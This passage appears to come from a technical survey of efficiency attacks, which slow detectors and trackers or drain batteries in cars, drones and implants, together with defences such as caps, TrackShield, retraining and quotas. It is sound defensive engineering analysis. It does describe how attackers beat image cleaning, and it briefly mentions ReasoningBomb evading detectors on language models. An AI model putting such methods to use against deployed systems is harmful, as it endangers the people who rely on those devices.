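An attack may be unable to slow a device enough to make it miss a deadline. In the Groundswell tests on a desktop graphics card, everything except NMS took 13.5 milliseconds, so NMS would have to take more than 19.5 milliseconds to miss a 33-millisecond deadline. By the formula fitted to those tests, that requires about 14,900 candidate boxes. YOLOv5 can propose 25,200, so the attack is feasible. YOLOv8 passes on about 8,000 at most, which would take NMS about 7 milliseconds. If YOLOv8's other stages also took 13.5 milliseconds, no input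 could make it miss the deadline by slowing NMS. An attack may also be too weak if the attacker can't visibly change the image. The barely noticeable pattern that Gu and colleagues tested in *TrackFlood* slowed ByteTrack but caused no missed deadlines.

The factor A also varies from scene to scene. In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues attacked seven recorded videos. In six of them, the attack multiplied the number of tracks in the tracker's memory by 82 to 201. These factors differ mostly because the quieter scenes started with fewer tracks. All six videos ended up with roughly 1,700 to 1,900 tracks, and the whole pipeline became 4.5 to 5.1 times slower. In the seventh, the attack raised the number of tracks only from about 42 to 50 and slowed the pipeline by 6%, which would not have been enough to miss the 50-millisecond deadline.

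A large slowdown factor can mean that the original processing time was short. Sistla, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, slowed detectors down by flipping a few bits in their stored parameters. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives the largest effect as 71.6 milliseconds, or a factor of 20.4, from 31 flipped bits, so the baseline must have been under 4 milliseconds. If the attack added the same 72 milliseconds to the 39-millisecond pipeline, each frame would take 111 milliseconds, a factor of 2.8. That would miss a 100-millisecond deadline, but a reader couldn't work this out from the factor of 20.4 alone.

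### The same test for a battery

Suppose a network normally uses a share s of a device's average power, and an attack multiplies the network's consumption by A during a fraction q of the time. The device's average power rises by a factor of 1 + sq(A − 1), so a battery that would have lasted for time L now lasts for

L / (1 + sq(A − 1))

Computing used up to about 5% of the power in the off-the-shelf drone described earlier. If an attack doubles the power used for computing throughout a flight, a 15-minute flight shrinks to 14.3 minutes. In the illustrative implant, the network used 10 of 41.7 microwatts, or 24%. If an attack permanently doubles the network's consumption, the battery lasts 6.1 years instead of 7.6, so the patient needs surgery about 18 months earlier.

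Some chips save energy by skipping the zeros in a network's activations, known as activation sparsity. Most published attacks that remove these zeros have less than doubled energy use. The table applies two of them to the implant. SkipSponge, which alters a trained network's biases, raised energy use by 1.4–13.1% according to the survey, and the strongest case of poisoned training raised it by 57%. These figures come from networks other than the implant's, so the battery lives in the table show only the approximate size of the effect.

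| Increase in the network's energy use | Time under attack | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 years |
| 13% (SkipSponge) | Always | 7.4 years |
| 57% (poisoned training) | Always | 6.7 years |
| 100% | Always | 6.1 years |
| 100% | One hour a day | 7.5 years |

A manufacturer can also start from the shortest acceptable life, L_min, and find the increase that would break it:

A > 1 + (L/L_min − 1)/(sq)

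If the implant must last at least seven years, a permanent 36% increase in the network's energy use is too much. An attacker who can reach the device for only one hour a day would have to multiply the network's energy use by about 9.6 during that hour to have the same effect.

The factor A has to include the number of inferences as well as the energy each one uses. This matters most for an implant that wakes its network only when a simple detector finds a suspicious heartbeat. In an invented example, the network averages 10 microwatts because it runs 1% of the time. An input that kept it running continuously would multiply its consumption by 100 and drain the battery in less than four months. No published attack described here has done this to an implant, but repeated false alarms would be much more serious than any loss of sparsity.

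### A late answer can cost a drone more than the energy to compute it

The battery formula leaves out the effect of delay on the safe flying speed, so the drone may be less safe than the formula makes it look. The next table is for a drone whose battery lasts 15 minutes and whose computing uses 5% of its power. It uses the safe speeds calculated earlier for braking at 5 m/s² and assumes that the rotors draw the same power at every speed.

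| Change | Range, sensing 10 m ahead | Range, sensing 2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None (reaction time 0.1 s) | 8.6 km | 3.6 km |
| Computing energy doubles | 8.2 km | 3.4 km |
| Reaction time doubles to 0.2 s | 8.1 km | 3.2 km |
| Reaction time rises to 1 s | 5.6 km | 1.5 km |

For the drone that senses 10 metres ahead, doubling the reaction time reduces range about as much as doubling the computing energy. A tenfold increase, similar to the one the Overload attack caused on a Jetson board, cuts that drone's range by a third and cuts the range of the drone with the shorter sensing range by more than half.

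The drone loses this range only if it slows down. If it keeps flying at 9.5 m/s with a reaction time of one second, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A designer can avoid that by basing the speed limit on the latency under attack, but then every flight has the shorter range, including flights without an attack.

### EVADE: testing published attacks on other models

All these calculations need a value for A, and a value measured on one detector may be wrong for another. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) examined this in *Latency NMS Attacks* using EVADE, a framework for assessing how practical an attack is. They tested Phantom Sponges, Overload, Beyond PhantomSponges and Daedalus, the four attacks on NMS whose code is public. Beyond PhantomSponges is a later variant of Phantom Sponges that makes the false boxes overlap less, so that NMS has more work. Daedalus aims mainly to cause wrong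 detections, but it also shrinks boxes so that NMS cannot remove them as duplicates.

Gu and colleagues describe the tests in their survey. The tests covered 15 models from the YOLO family of detectors, seven hardware platforms, three datasets and three file formats for deploying a model. They also included models with weights rounded to 8-bit integers, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. Altogether, Monteuuis and colleagues generated 114 sets of attacked images.

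The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model a car uses. Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges each use one fixed pattern for all images, and these patterns stopped working on images from another dataset, even when both datasets showed traffic. But converting a model to a different file format did not protect it, and Overload also worked on the models with 8-bit weights.

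Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on each platform with artificial sets of boxes and compared the times with latency budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They concluded that the attacks cannot produce enough boxes to exceed those budgets when NMS runs on a GPU. On a CPU, the delay depended on how many candidates the model can pass to NMS. YOLOv5's limit of about 25,000 was enough to reach a delay of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's limit of about 8,000 kept the delay below 500 milliseconds.

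They also tried three defences. The figures below are for YOLOv8n, the smallest version of YOLOv8. With this model, NMS normally leaves about five or six boxes per image.

| Defence | Boxes left after NMS under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 152–300 |
| PDM-Pure, a model that cleans the image before detection | 5 |
| JPEG compression of the image | Close to normal for three attacks, 55 for Overload |
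| Keeping at most 10 boxes after NMS | 6–8 |

JPEG compression was less reliable on other models. On YOLOv12n, for example, Daedalus still left 64 boxes after compression. Even so, compression matters because many cameras compress their images anyway, and a pattern that does not survive it would fail even if nobody had planned a defence.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not cause the slowdowns claimed for them or transfer to other models, and that "in their current form, NMS latency attacks are just fantasy". Just before that, they write more cautiously that the results suggest limited practical impact "under these conditions".

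### How far the verdict reaches

Gu and colleagues accept the results on transfer but question the conclusion about hardware. Monteuuis and colleagues inferred the delays from the artificial boxes, the models' limits and the chosen budgets, rather than timing every attack on every platform. This method is reasonable and covers inputs that nobody has tried, but its results are only as accurate as the assumed budgets and settings.

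Gu and colleagues also object to counting the boxes that remain after NMS. The software in these tests runs NMS on all the candidates and then discards results beyond a set maximum, normally 300. Lowering the maximum to 10 guarantees a count of 10 or less but does not show that NMS finished sooner. The result for PDM-Pure is stronger evidence because PDM-Pure cleans the image before the detector processes it, so fewer candidates probably reached NMS. Neither PDM-Pure nor JPEG compression was tested against an attacker who had designed the image to survive the cleaning. In the GateDrain study, such attackers defeated all twelve simple cleaning methods tested.

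Direct timings on embedded boards are more worrying. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Can't Slow Me Down* that a Jetson Orin NX processed 13 frames a second under attack, and 43 after they retrained the detector to resist it. At 13 frames a second, each frame takes 77 milliseconds, which is far too slow for a camera that delivers one every 33 milliseconds but is within a 100-millisecond budget and would just meet the 80 milliseconds that the car needs. Both sides can therefore be right about the same board, because some of their disagreement is about which deadline applies.

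Chen and colleagues measured an average of 230 milliseconds for Overload on the older Jetson NX. This result is harder to reconcile with EVADE, because it exceeds 100 milliseconds on a board with a GPU. The settings may explain the difference. According to the survey, the original attack papers left out the image resolution, confidence threshold, candidate limit and type of NMS, all of which strongly affect the delay. For a single device, the test with the largest possible number of candidates shows whether the attack would disable it, as long as the test uses the device's actual settings.

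EVADE did not test trackers, which run after NMS and are where SlowTrack causes most of its delay. In *TrackShield*, SlowTrack raised tracking time to 140 milliseconds even though the detector kept at most 500 boxes per frame. A device could therefore pass every test in EVADE and still be far too slow because of its tracker.

The sceptical verdict comes from people who also build latency attacks. Monteuuis co-wrote CP-FREEZER, which slows processing in cars through the data they share by radio. Monteuuis and Petit both co-wrote DetStorm, the projector attack by Muller and colleagues that multiplied the number of detected objects about sixfold. EVADE left out DetStorm because its code is not public, which is slightly odd given their involvement, although using only public code lets others repeat the tests. EVADE argues that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges but does not measure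 this.

EVADE is good evidence that an attacker cannot rely on a published pattern to slow down an unfamiliar car. It is weaker evidence about the longest time a given device could take to process an input, especially when the attacker has the exact model.

### What the attacker has to know

Most attacks in this field are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the result. A grey-box attacker knows the type of network but not its weights, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Black-box attackers can try changes and watch the responses, or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

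EVADE's results suggest that NMS attacks often fail on models they were not designed for, but keeping a model secret is still not a reliable defence. An attacker can design one pattern against several likely models at once, as SlowPerception did with three versions of YOLO. If a manufacturer uses a public model without retraining it, the attacker can obtain the weights. *Steal Now and Attack Later*, another attack in the survey, collects reusable image fragments and combines them into pictures that make a detector report many false objects. It reportedly worked on several common detectors and on Google's online image-recognition service without any knowledge of the models, although the researchers did not time it on an embedded device.

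An attacker may need to know much less about the tracker than about the detector. In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues made images to overload the tracker ByteTrack, then fed the resulting boxes to BoT-SORT, which also runs a second network on every box to recognise objects by their appearance. Tracking time rose from 109 milliseconds to 26.7 seconds per frame, even though the attack had never been adjusted for BoT-SORT. Large numbers of false boxes slow almost any tracker that accepts them, so keeping the tracker secret would have given no protection here.

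### Access and cost per attempt

The effort for each attempt depends on how the attacker gets the altered data into the device:

| What the attacker can do | Example | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Alter each camera frame digitally | DeepSloth, against early exit | About 2 ms per image on a data-centre GPU |
| Alter each camera frame digitally | SlowTrack, as used in *TrackShield* | 220 optimisation steps per pair of frames |
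| Add one fixed pattern to all sensor data | Attack on spiking networks | About a minute, once per network |
| Submit images to a recognition service | *Steal Now and Attack Later* | Less than $1 per image |
| Project patterns onto the scene | SlowPerception | A projector costing about $500, set up at the right place |
| Change the stored model | Bit flips by Sistla and colleagues | 31 flipped bits |

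These figures can rule out some attacks. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a pair of frames every 67 milliseconds. To alter them live, the attacker in *TrackShield* would have to complete each of the 220 steps in 0.3 milliseconds, and every step includes at least one run of the detector. *TrackShield* prepared its frames in advance from recorded video. It also set no limit on how visible the changes could be, and the tracker reported about 470 false objects per frame. The 176-millisecond result is a useful stress test of the tracker, but it gives little indication of how likely such an attack is in traffic.

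The attacker's access also determines whether an efficiency attack is worthwhile. An attacker who can rewrite every camera frame or replace the model could disable the device outright, so slowing it down benefits them only if the slowdown is harder to notice or lasts longer than an outright failure.

Gu and colleagues recommend separating the cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and counting the failures. The average cost of one success is then

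development cost / number of successes + cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose a pattern costs $2,000 to develop, each attempt costs $50, and one attempt in ten works (all invented figures). A single success costs $2,500 on average, but if the attacker reuses the pattern until it has worked 20 times, the average falls to $600 per success. Costs are higher if patterns transfer poorly between models, because the attacker has to develop a new one for each model. A manufacturer that retrains its detector with each software update may also force the attacker to start again.

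A high cost does not rule out an attack on a vehicle because, as Gu and colleagues point out, someone who wants to cause physical harm may be willing to spend a lot to delay a single action. An attack on a car also has to last only a few seconds, so a projector beside one junction can be enough.

An attack that lasts a few seconds has almost no effect on an implant. Doubling the 10-microwatt network's consumption for ten seconds uses an extra 100 microjoules, which shortens the battery's life by 2.4 seconds. To bring the surgery forward by 18 months, the attacker has to keep the consumption doubled for years. The realistic ways to do that are to tamper with the network's training, its model file or a software update, or to find an input that keeps waking the network.

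## Limiting the work a network may do

If a plausible attack would disable a device, the engineer can add slack, with a faster chip or a larger battery, or limit how much work an input can cause. Limits are often cheaper, but most make the device less accurate or less efficient even when nobody is attacking it. It makes sense to start with limits that hold for every input, then add measures that only make an attack less likely to succeed.

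### Doing the same work for every input

The simplest limit is a design that never skips computation. The engineer leaves out early exits, gates and patch-dropping, and picks a detector that does not need non-maximum suppression (NMS). An attacker then cannot add work by preventing the network from skipping steps.

The device also loses the average savings, because without its exits the early-exit network from the first example always does about 2.3 times its average arithmetic. A car can usually tolerate this, since drawing 100 watts reduces its range by about 1%. The implant that wakes its network 1% of the time would empty its battery in under four months if it ran the network constantly, which is the result an attacker would want. Designs that always do the same amount of work therefore suit devices that are short of time better than devices that are short of energy.

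In their survey, Gu and colleagues suggest a compromise, an early-exit network with a maximum depth per unit of time, however unsure it is. Suppose 20% of ordinary images need the whole network and the engineer allows 30 full runs in every 100 frames. If the other 70 stop at the first exit, the average cannot exceed

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51

of the full arithmetic. Once the 30 runs are gone, the remaining images get the first exit's answer even if it is a poor one. This protects the battery but not the deadline, because a single frame can still take the full time. Gu and colleagues call this kind of design largely unexplored.

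Detectors without NMS have become more practical now that they can run in real time on stronger embedded boards. In 2025, *Can't Slow Me Down*, by Wang and colleagues, argued that these detectors were far from real-time speed on embedded boards and required changes to software already installed on devices. In *TrackFlood*, however, Gu and colleagues ran YOLOv10 and the tracker ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin. Under a weak attack, 99% of frames took about 6 milliseconds or less, not counting image preparation and output decoding. The tracker's work still depends on the number of boxes, so the tracker needs its own limit.

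An engineer who keeps NMS could in principle make it take the same time for every image. Researchers have proposed this mainly to stop attackers from using its timing to learn about the model. *TrackShield* (Gu et al.) points out that the code these researchers released contains only the timing attack, not the constant-time version of NMS.

### Why the position of a cap matters

A cap limits the number of items, such as boxes, that a stage handles. An admission cap limits the items entering a compute-heavy stage, so it bounds that stage's work. An emission cap limits the results leaving a stage, so it bounds only the next stage's work.

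Suppose an attacker makes all 25,200 of YOLOv5's candidate boxes pass the confidence filter:

| Cap | Most pairs NMS may have to compare | Most boxes the tracker receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 318 million | 25,200 |
| Emission cap of 300 after NMS | 318 million | 300 |
| Admission cap of 1,000 before NMS | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 500,000 | 300 |

According to the formula fitted to the RTX 3090 measurements, the boxes add about 51 milliseconds to NMS in the first two rows and less than 0.1 milliseconds in the other rows. The software still has to rank all 25,200 candidates to find the best 1,000, but this takes far less work than comparing every pair.

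An emission cap could save some work if NMS stopped once it had kept 300 boxes. It would then need at most 300 × 25,200, or 7.6 million, comparisons. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the common YOLO software does not stop early, so EVADE's limit of 10 boxes could not have shortened NMS.

YOLOv5 also has a setting for an admission cap, but its default of 30,000 is higher than the number of candidates from a 640-by-640 image, so it has no effect at that image size. Gu and colleagues found no published measurements of how NMS time under attack changes with an admission cap, so an engineer has to measure this on the device.

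For a model that writes text, a cap on the number of tokens limits both time and energy, because each token takes one run of the decoder. For the driving model in the earlier example, a maximum of 25 tokens keeps the answer within 0.95 seconds. Instructing the model to be brief does not enforce a limit, since it may still write more.

### Choosing a cap from ordinary traffic

The cap on candidates must be low enough for the hardware to meet its deadline and high enough for the busiest ordinary scene. On the RTX 3090, NMS could handle about 14,900 candidates before the detector missed a 33-millisecond deadline, while an ordinary street scene produces about 100. A cap of 2,000 would add only 0.3 milliseconds and leave plenty of room for crowds. If the busiest scene needs a higher cap than the hardware allows, the device is too slow even without an attacker.

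Engineers often count the items in many ordinary frames and set the cap at the 99th percentile. The cap then drops items from the remaining 1% of frames, which will mostly come from crowded streets, where losing a real pedestrian matters most. If the hardware allows it, engineers should instead set the cap at the highest count in the busiest recordings, plus a margin.

Wang and colleagues object that a high cap still lets false objects through, while a low one rejects real objects in crowded scenes. Rejecting real objects is a serious problem. Letting some false objects through matters less if the cap is meant to keep the device on time, because it can do that without removing all of them.

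The engineer also has to decide which items to keep. Most caps keep the boxes with the highest confidence, so a half-hidden pedestrian may be among the first dropped. An attacker who knows this can give false boxes higher confidence than real ones. Exempting pedestrians from the cap would let an attacker add any number of false pedestrians. A separate cap for each class is safer, though it can also drop real objects.

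### TrackShield's limits inside the tracker

SlowTrack defeats a cap on the detector's output by filling the tracker's memory over many frames. The TrackShield defence therefore works inside the tracker. It protects ByteTrack, which matches boxes to tracks in three rounds: confident boxes first, then less confident ones, and finally the leftovers against tracks it has not yet confirmed. Gu and colleagues added three limits:

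1. **Caps on tracks and boxes in each round.** These are always on. In the main test, they admitted 24 tracks and 20 boxes to the first round, 4 and 19 to the second, and 2 and 4 to the third. Boxes with high confidence and tracks with a long unbroken run of matches go first.
2. **A limit on new tracks.** If a frame looks unusual, the tracker may start at most 15 tracks in it.
3. **Pruning.** If at least three of the last five frames look unusual, the tracker deletes every track that meets two of three conditions: it is under three frames old, it has fewer than two matches in a row, or its confidence is below 0.3.

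The caps allow at most

24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

pairs per frame. Without them, the attack filled the memory with about 1,700 tracks, which the tracker may have to compare with up to 500 boxes, or 850,000 pairs.

TrackShield judges whether a frame is unusual by comparing it with recent normal frames. It uses the number of tracks, how fast that number is growing, how many boxes match no track, and what share of tracks and boxes are matched. It does not use running times, so a hot chip or a busy processor cannot trigger it.

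The table gives the results on a Jetson AGX Orin:

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time per frame | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, limit on new tracks and pruning only | 365 | 44.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, all three | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

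The caps made the largest difference, but they would not have protected this device on their own, because the whole pipeline still took about 52 milliseconds on average. The caps also let the tracker's memory grow, because the tracker keeps any active track that a cap excludes, and in this software such a track never expires. The number of tracks therefore rose throughout the test, and a longer attack would have pushed the average number above 490. The tracker has to predict a position for every stored track, even one it never compares with a box.

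With all three limits, a frame took about 46 milliseconds on average during an attack, leaving 4 milliseconds of slack. If heat slowed every stage by 15%, the average would rise to 53 milliseconds and most frames would be late again. Without an attack, a frame would take 46 milliseconds at the same heat, so testing a hot device on ordinary video would not reveal the problem.

### On time but almost blind

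TrackShield restored the timing but not the accuracy. Gu and colleagues counted 12,075 real objects in 400 frames of video, counting each object once per frame in which it appeared. Under attack, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of them and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it reported only 36 to 44 false objects, depending on the setting, but it missed 12,047 real ones and found 28.

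Most of this damage comes from the attack, which corrupts the detector's output before the tracker receives it, but pruning adds to the damage by deleting new tracks. A new track is always under three frames old and has no run of matches, so it meets two of the conditions for deletion. In one of the accuracy tests, pruning was active in 341 of the 400 frames and deleted all 1,361 tracks that began in those frames. While pruning is on, the tracker cannot start following a pedestrian who steps into the road.

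If limits on a network's work remove every object from its output, the car's planner receives the same empty list as it would on an empty road. A car that uses such limits has to signal to its planner when they are cutting tracks or boxes, so that the planner does not treat the list as complete.

On ordinary video, TrackShield added about 1 millisecond per frame and lowered the tracking score, MOTA, from 57.6 to 56.5. MOTA is 100 for perfect tracking and drops with each missed object, false object and mistaken identity. At the most sensitive setting tested, TrackShield treated almost every ordinary frame as unusual, and the score fell to 17.4. Exempting tracks in their first frame and relaxing the rule on matches prevented this drop. But under attack, the same changes let about 6,000 false objects through, and the tracker still missed over 95% of the real ones.

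The caps may also fit ordinary traffic less well than these scores suggest, because Gu and colleagues calibrated them on the same video they used for testing. They set each of the six caps near the 99th percentile, but at the default setting at least one cap cut something in 11% of ordinary frames, partly because different frames can exceed different caps. A car also drives through many kinds of street. Another of their videos averaged 41.5 tracks, so the 24-track cap from the main test would have excluded many real people there.

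The attack slowed the pipeline by only 6% on that busier video, but TrackShield still cut the number of tracks from about 50 to 4, so the defence probably did more harm than the attack. On the six videos where the attack worked, TrackShield made tracking 23 to 27 times faster.

Gu and colleagues made the altered frames for the undefended tracker and replayed them, so their tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker still cannot exceed the 564 pairs, but could target work outside the caps, which can take much longer than the capped work. In their test with BoT-SORT, TrackShield cut tracking time from 26.7 to 10.9 seconds per frame. Nearly all of the remaining time went to the network that recognises objects by appearance, which processed every box before the caps applied.

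### A cap between the detector and the tracker

A cap in front of the tracker would also have limited the appearance network's work. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues tested two versions. One limits the total number of boxes per frame, and the other divides the image into regions and admits at most three boxes from each, so that false boxes spread across the image cannot all get through. They measured how many of the detector's boxes on ordinary frames each cap would keep, and how much slower the attack made the detector and ByteTrack together:

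| Cap | RT-DETR: boxes kept | RT-DETR: slowdown | YOLO26: boxes kept | YOLO26: slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.08× | 100% | 1.17× |
| 40 boxes | 97% | 1.07× | Not tested | Not tested |
| 20 boxes | 70% | 1.06× | Not tested | Not tested |
| 10 boxes | 42% | 1.01× | 95% | 1.10× |
| 5 boxes | Not tested | Not tested | 67% | 1.03× |
| 3 boxes per region | 33% | 1.04× | 88% | 1.09× |

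For RT-DETR, the cap of 10 discards 58% of the ordinary boxes to avoid an 8% slowdown. That loss is not justified in this test, because the barely visible pattern caused ByteTrack to miss no deadlines even without the cap. Gu and colleagues did not test the caps against their stronger pattern, where the benefit should be larger. They also counted the discarded boxes without checking whether they contained pedestrians or parked cars.

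A looser cap is still useful because it limits attacks that nobody has tried yet. If the tracker remembers unmatched tracks for R frames and the cap admits K boxes per frame, the number of pairs it may have to compare per frame is about

R × K²

With R = 30, a cap of 40 boxes allows about 48,000 pairs and a cap of 20 allows 12,000. Without a cap, RT-DETR's 300 output slots would allow 2.7 million. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of boxes, even a generous cap removes most of the possible work. Combining this cap with caps inside the tracker would limit both the number of boxes that arrive and the later work of matching them.

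### Training the detector to resist

Caps do not correct the detector's mistakes, whereas retraining is meant to prevent false boxes and so could protect accuracy as well as timing. Wang and colleagues' method, Underload, trains the detector on images altered to produce false objects, so that it learns to give those objects low confidence.

They found that these attacks create false objects more easily in the background than on top of real objects. Underload therefore mainly alters the background during training, which leaves the real objects clearer to learn from. It repeats the training until the average number of boxes under attack falls below the number the device's hardware can process in time.

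This is the retraining that raised the Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames a second under attack. Its effect on accuracy depended on the images. The scores below are for YOLOv5s, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Images | Ordinary: before → after retraining | Under Overload: before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (PASCAL VOC) | 73.3 → 68.9 | 4.5 → 53.3 |
| Driving scenes (BDD) | 50.7 → 34.6 | 4.7 → 26.5 |

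The detector lost about a third of its score on ordinary driving images, which matters more for a car than the small loss on everyday photographs that Wang and colleagues emphasise. A manufacturer using this defence would accept worse detection on every journey to guard against an attack that may never happen. Caps on NMS and the tracker could protect the deadline with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

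Retraining also gives no upper bound on time, so the device would still need its caps. The target is an average number of boxes, which a single image can exceed. Pixels in the training images were changed by at most 1 of 255 brightness levels, while the patterns in *TrackFlood* changed pixels by up to 8 or 32 levels.

Retraining can also repair a network that an attacker has poisoned to use more energy. Cinà and colleagues retrained such networks with the attacker's extra loss term reversed, so that training rewarded zero activations. When they gave this term too much weight, the networks became very efficient but too inaccurate to use.

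### Cleaning the image first

An attack pattern depends on exact pixel values, so slightly changing the image can spoil the attack. Schoof and colleagues, who devised Beyond PhantomSponges, randomly changed the height of each image before detection. Gu and colleagues report in *TrackShield* that this reduced NMS time by up to 90% on an attacked YOLOv5 model. The method needs no retraining and little computation.

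Compression can add even less work if the camera already does it. DefQ, a defence for early-exit networks, changes how strongly the camera's JPEG step rounds off different levels of detail. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, it removed most of DeepSloth's effect, and at least 85% of images exited the network early again.

The DefQ paper expected such methods to keep working against an attacker who knew about them. The GateDrain study tested this on its image classifier with twelve simple cleaning methods, including JPEG compression, added noise, blurring filters and random resizing. An adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step when calculating the pattern, using a smooth approximation if the step rounds values and averaging over many random versions if it is random. With this approach, at least 99.8% of the attacked images went to the server, almost the same as with no cleaning.

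Nobody has published the same test for resizing against NMS attacks, but there is little reason to expect a better result. Cleaning is still worth including where it adds almost no time or energy use, since it stops attackers who reuse a published pattern. It should not be relied on to keep the device within its time limit.

### Monitoring, and quotas on energy and requests

A monitor can record the time and energy of each inference, the share of nonzero activations, and the number of bounding boxes and object tracks. These figures help to find faults and wear as well as attacks, but a crowded street also raises most of them. If the alarm threshold is set high enough to avoid false alarms in ordinary traffic, an attacker may be able to stay just below it.

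Experience with language models suggests that detectors alone are not enough. According to the survey, ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes such models reason at great length, got past three kinds of detector at least 98% of the time. A quota limits the total work whether or not an input is malicious, so it does not depend on detecting the attack.

The implant that wakes its network for suspicious heartbeats is a good candidate for an energy quota. Its network runs 1% of the time and uses 0.86 joules a day. A daily quota of twice that amount would limit the network's average power to 20 microwatts, so the battery would last at least 6.1 years. Without a quota, the battery could run out in under four months.

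The attacker can still do harm by using up the quota. Constant triggering makes the network use up the day's energy in 29 minutes, after which it stays off until midnight. Dividing the quota into hours limits the network to 72 seconds of running time per hour but guarantees that it can run again the next hour. The designer can also reserve part of the energy for scheduled checks, as Stajano and Anderson proposed for their thermometer. If the implant cannot measure energy, it can count inferences and multiply by the most energy one inference can use. The test with zero-skipping turned off provides that maximum.

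Servers need quotas on requests. Against the GateDrain attack, Gu and colleagues limited the number of requests from each client and reserved some capacity for clients that had proved their identity. This protects identified clients, but an attacker can get around the individual limits by posing as many clients at once. A further limit on the combined requests of all unidentified clients prevents this. According to the survey, it cut the 99th-percentile latency for honest clients from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server then rejected 52% of honest requests from unidentified clients, up from 2.8%, and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5% because the rejected devices had to use their own weaker networks. A car maker whose vehicles all identify themselves would avoid most of these rejections and the resulting loss of accuracy.

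### When every stage keeps to its limit

A device can miss its deadline even if every cap works. In an invented example, the deadline is 50 milliseconds and the network always takes 34. Non-maximum suppression normally takes 2 milliseconds and its cap keeps it below 8, while the tracker normally takes 3 and its caps keep it below 12. The total is normally 39 milliseconds, but it can reach almost 54 if both capped steps run close to their limits in the same frame.

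| Situation | Total time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary frame | 34 + 2 + 3 = 39 ms |
| NMS at its limit | 34 + 8 + 3 = 45 ms |
| Tracker at its limit | 34 + 2 + 12 = 48 ms |
| Both at their limits | 34 + 8 + 12 = 54 ms |

False boxes add work for both non-maximum suppression and the tracker, so an attack may well push both to their limits in the same frame. An engineer who tests one stage at a time would miss this and pass this device.

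Work that stays within the limit for each frame can add up over time. An early-exit network that runs to the end on every frame may meet each deadline and still drain the battery early. A stage without a cap, such as BoT-SORT's appearance network, can exceed the deadline by itself. Limits can also replace one harm with another. When Li and colleagues limited the queues in the chain that AESOP attacked, the system discarded most of its work.

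The engineer can lower the caps until the time limits of all stages add up to less than the deadline, even with the chip at its hottest and other software running. In the example, the tracker's limit would have to fall from 12 to under 8 milliseconds. This method is easy to check, but it may discard real objects in frames where NMS finished early enough to leave time for processing them.

A more flexible method gives each frame one time budget for all its stages. If 42 of the 50 milliseconds have been used when the tracker starts, it admits only as many tracks and boxes as it can match in the remaining 8. Gu and colleagues argue in their survey that limits on separate stages cannot guarantee a limit on the total without some shared accounting of this kind. They found no published defence shown to limit the work an attack causes across a whole system.

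Because any of these calculations can be wrong, the device also needs a final cut-off. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, describes thresholds that end processing with an error once an input takes too much time or energy. Where the software checks the limit also matters. The common YOLO software has a time limit for NMS, but when it runs out, the software only skips the remaining images in a batch, which would not help a car that processes one frame at a time. Work already running on a GPU is also hard to interrupt, so the cut-off has to come early enough for that work to finish before the deadline. After a cut-off, the device has no new result for that frame.

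## What the device does when a limit is reached

When a device reaches a limit, it stays on time but has a missing, partial or older result, so safety depends on what it does next. Along with the signal that a cap has cut the list of objects, each result should include the time of its camera frame, so that the planner can recognise when the software is repeating an old result. The planner should treat any road not covered by a recent result as unknown, not empty.

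### Detecting a missing result

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that runs down to zero unless software keeps resetting it. If it reaches zero, it restarts the processor or triggers the fallback. Engineers often let a small background task reset the timer, but that task can run normally while the network is stuck or seconds behind, so only a complete result from a recent frame should reset it.

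Restarting the processor is a poor response in a moving car because reloading the network can take seconds. If an attacker's pattern is still in view, the restarted network will miss its deadline again.

For a gap of a few frames, the device can skip the late frames and predict each object's position from the last good one, since its tracker already makes such predictions. If the prediction assumes constant speed and the vehicle ahead brakes at 7 m/s², the position error after t seconds is ½ × 7 × t² metres, which is 14 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and 3.5 metres after one second. Prediction also can't include a pedestrian who stepped out after the last good frame, so the device needs a strict limit on how long it may rely on prediction.

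### Dropping less critical work first

In 2007 Steve Vestal, then at Honeywell, proposed a mixed-criticality model for scheduling tasks of different importance on the same processor. Each critical task has at least two estimates of its worst-case execution time. The shorter one may be the longest time seen in tests, and the longer one has stronger evidence behind it. Later versions of the model start by scheduling tasks with the shorter estimates, and drop less critical tasks as soon as a critical task runs longer than its shorter estimate.

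Suppose a drone's processor must run two programs every 100 milliseconds, flight control and a neural network that labels objects for the operator (all figures here are invented). Flight control is estimated to take 20 milliseconds normally and 50 at most, and the network is allowed 60, so the two normally need 80 milliseconds. If flight control takes longer than 20, the scheduler drops the network so that flight control has time for its full 50. If the network exceeds 60, the scheduler cuts it off.

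This works less well when the network itself is critical, as in obstacle avoidance, because the network then needs a reliable long estimate too, and that is hard to obtain for a GPU.

### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. A monitor lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still bring the machine to safety. For a car whose simple controller just brakes, the condition is

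clear road remaining ≥ v × switching time + v²/(2a)

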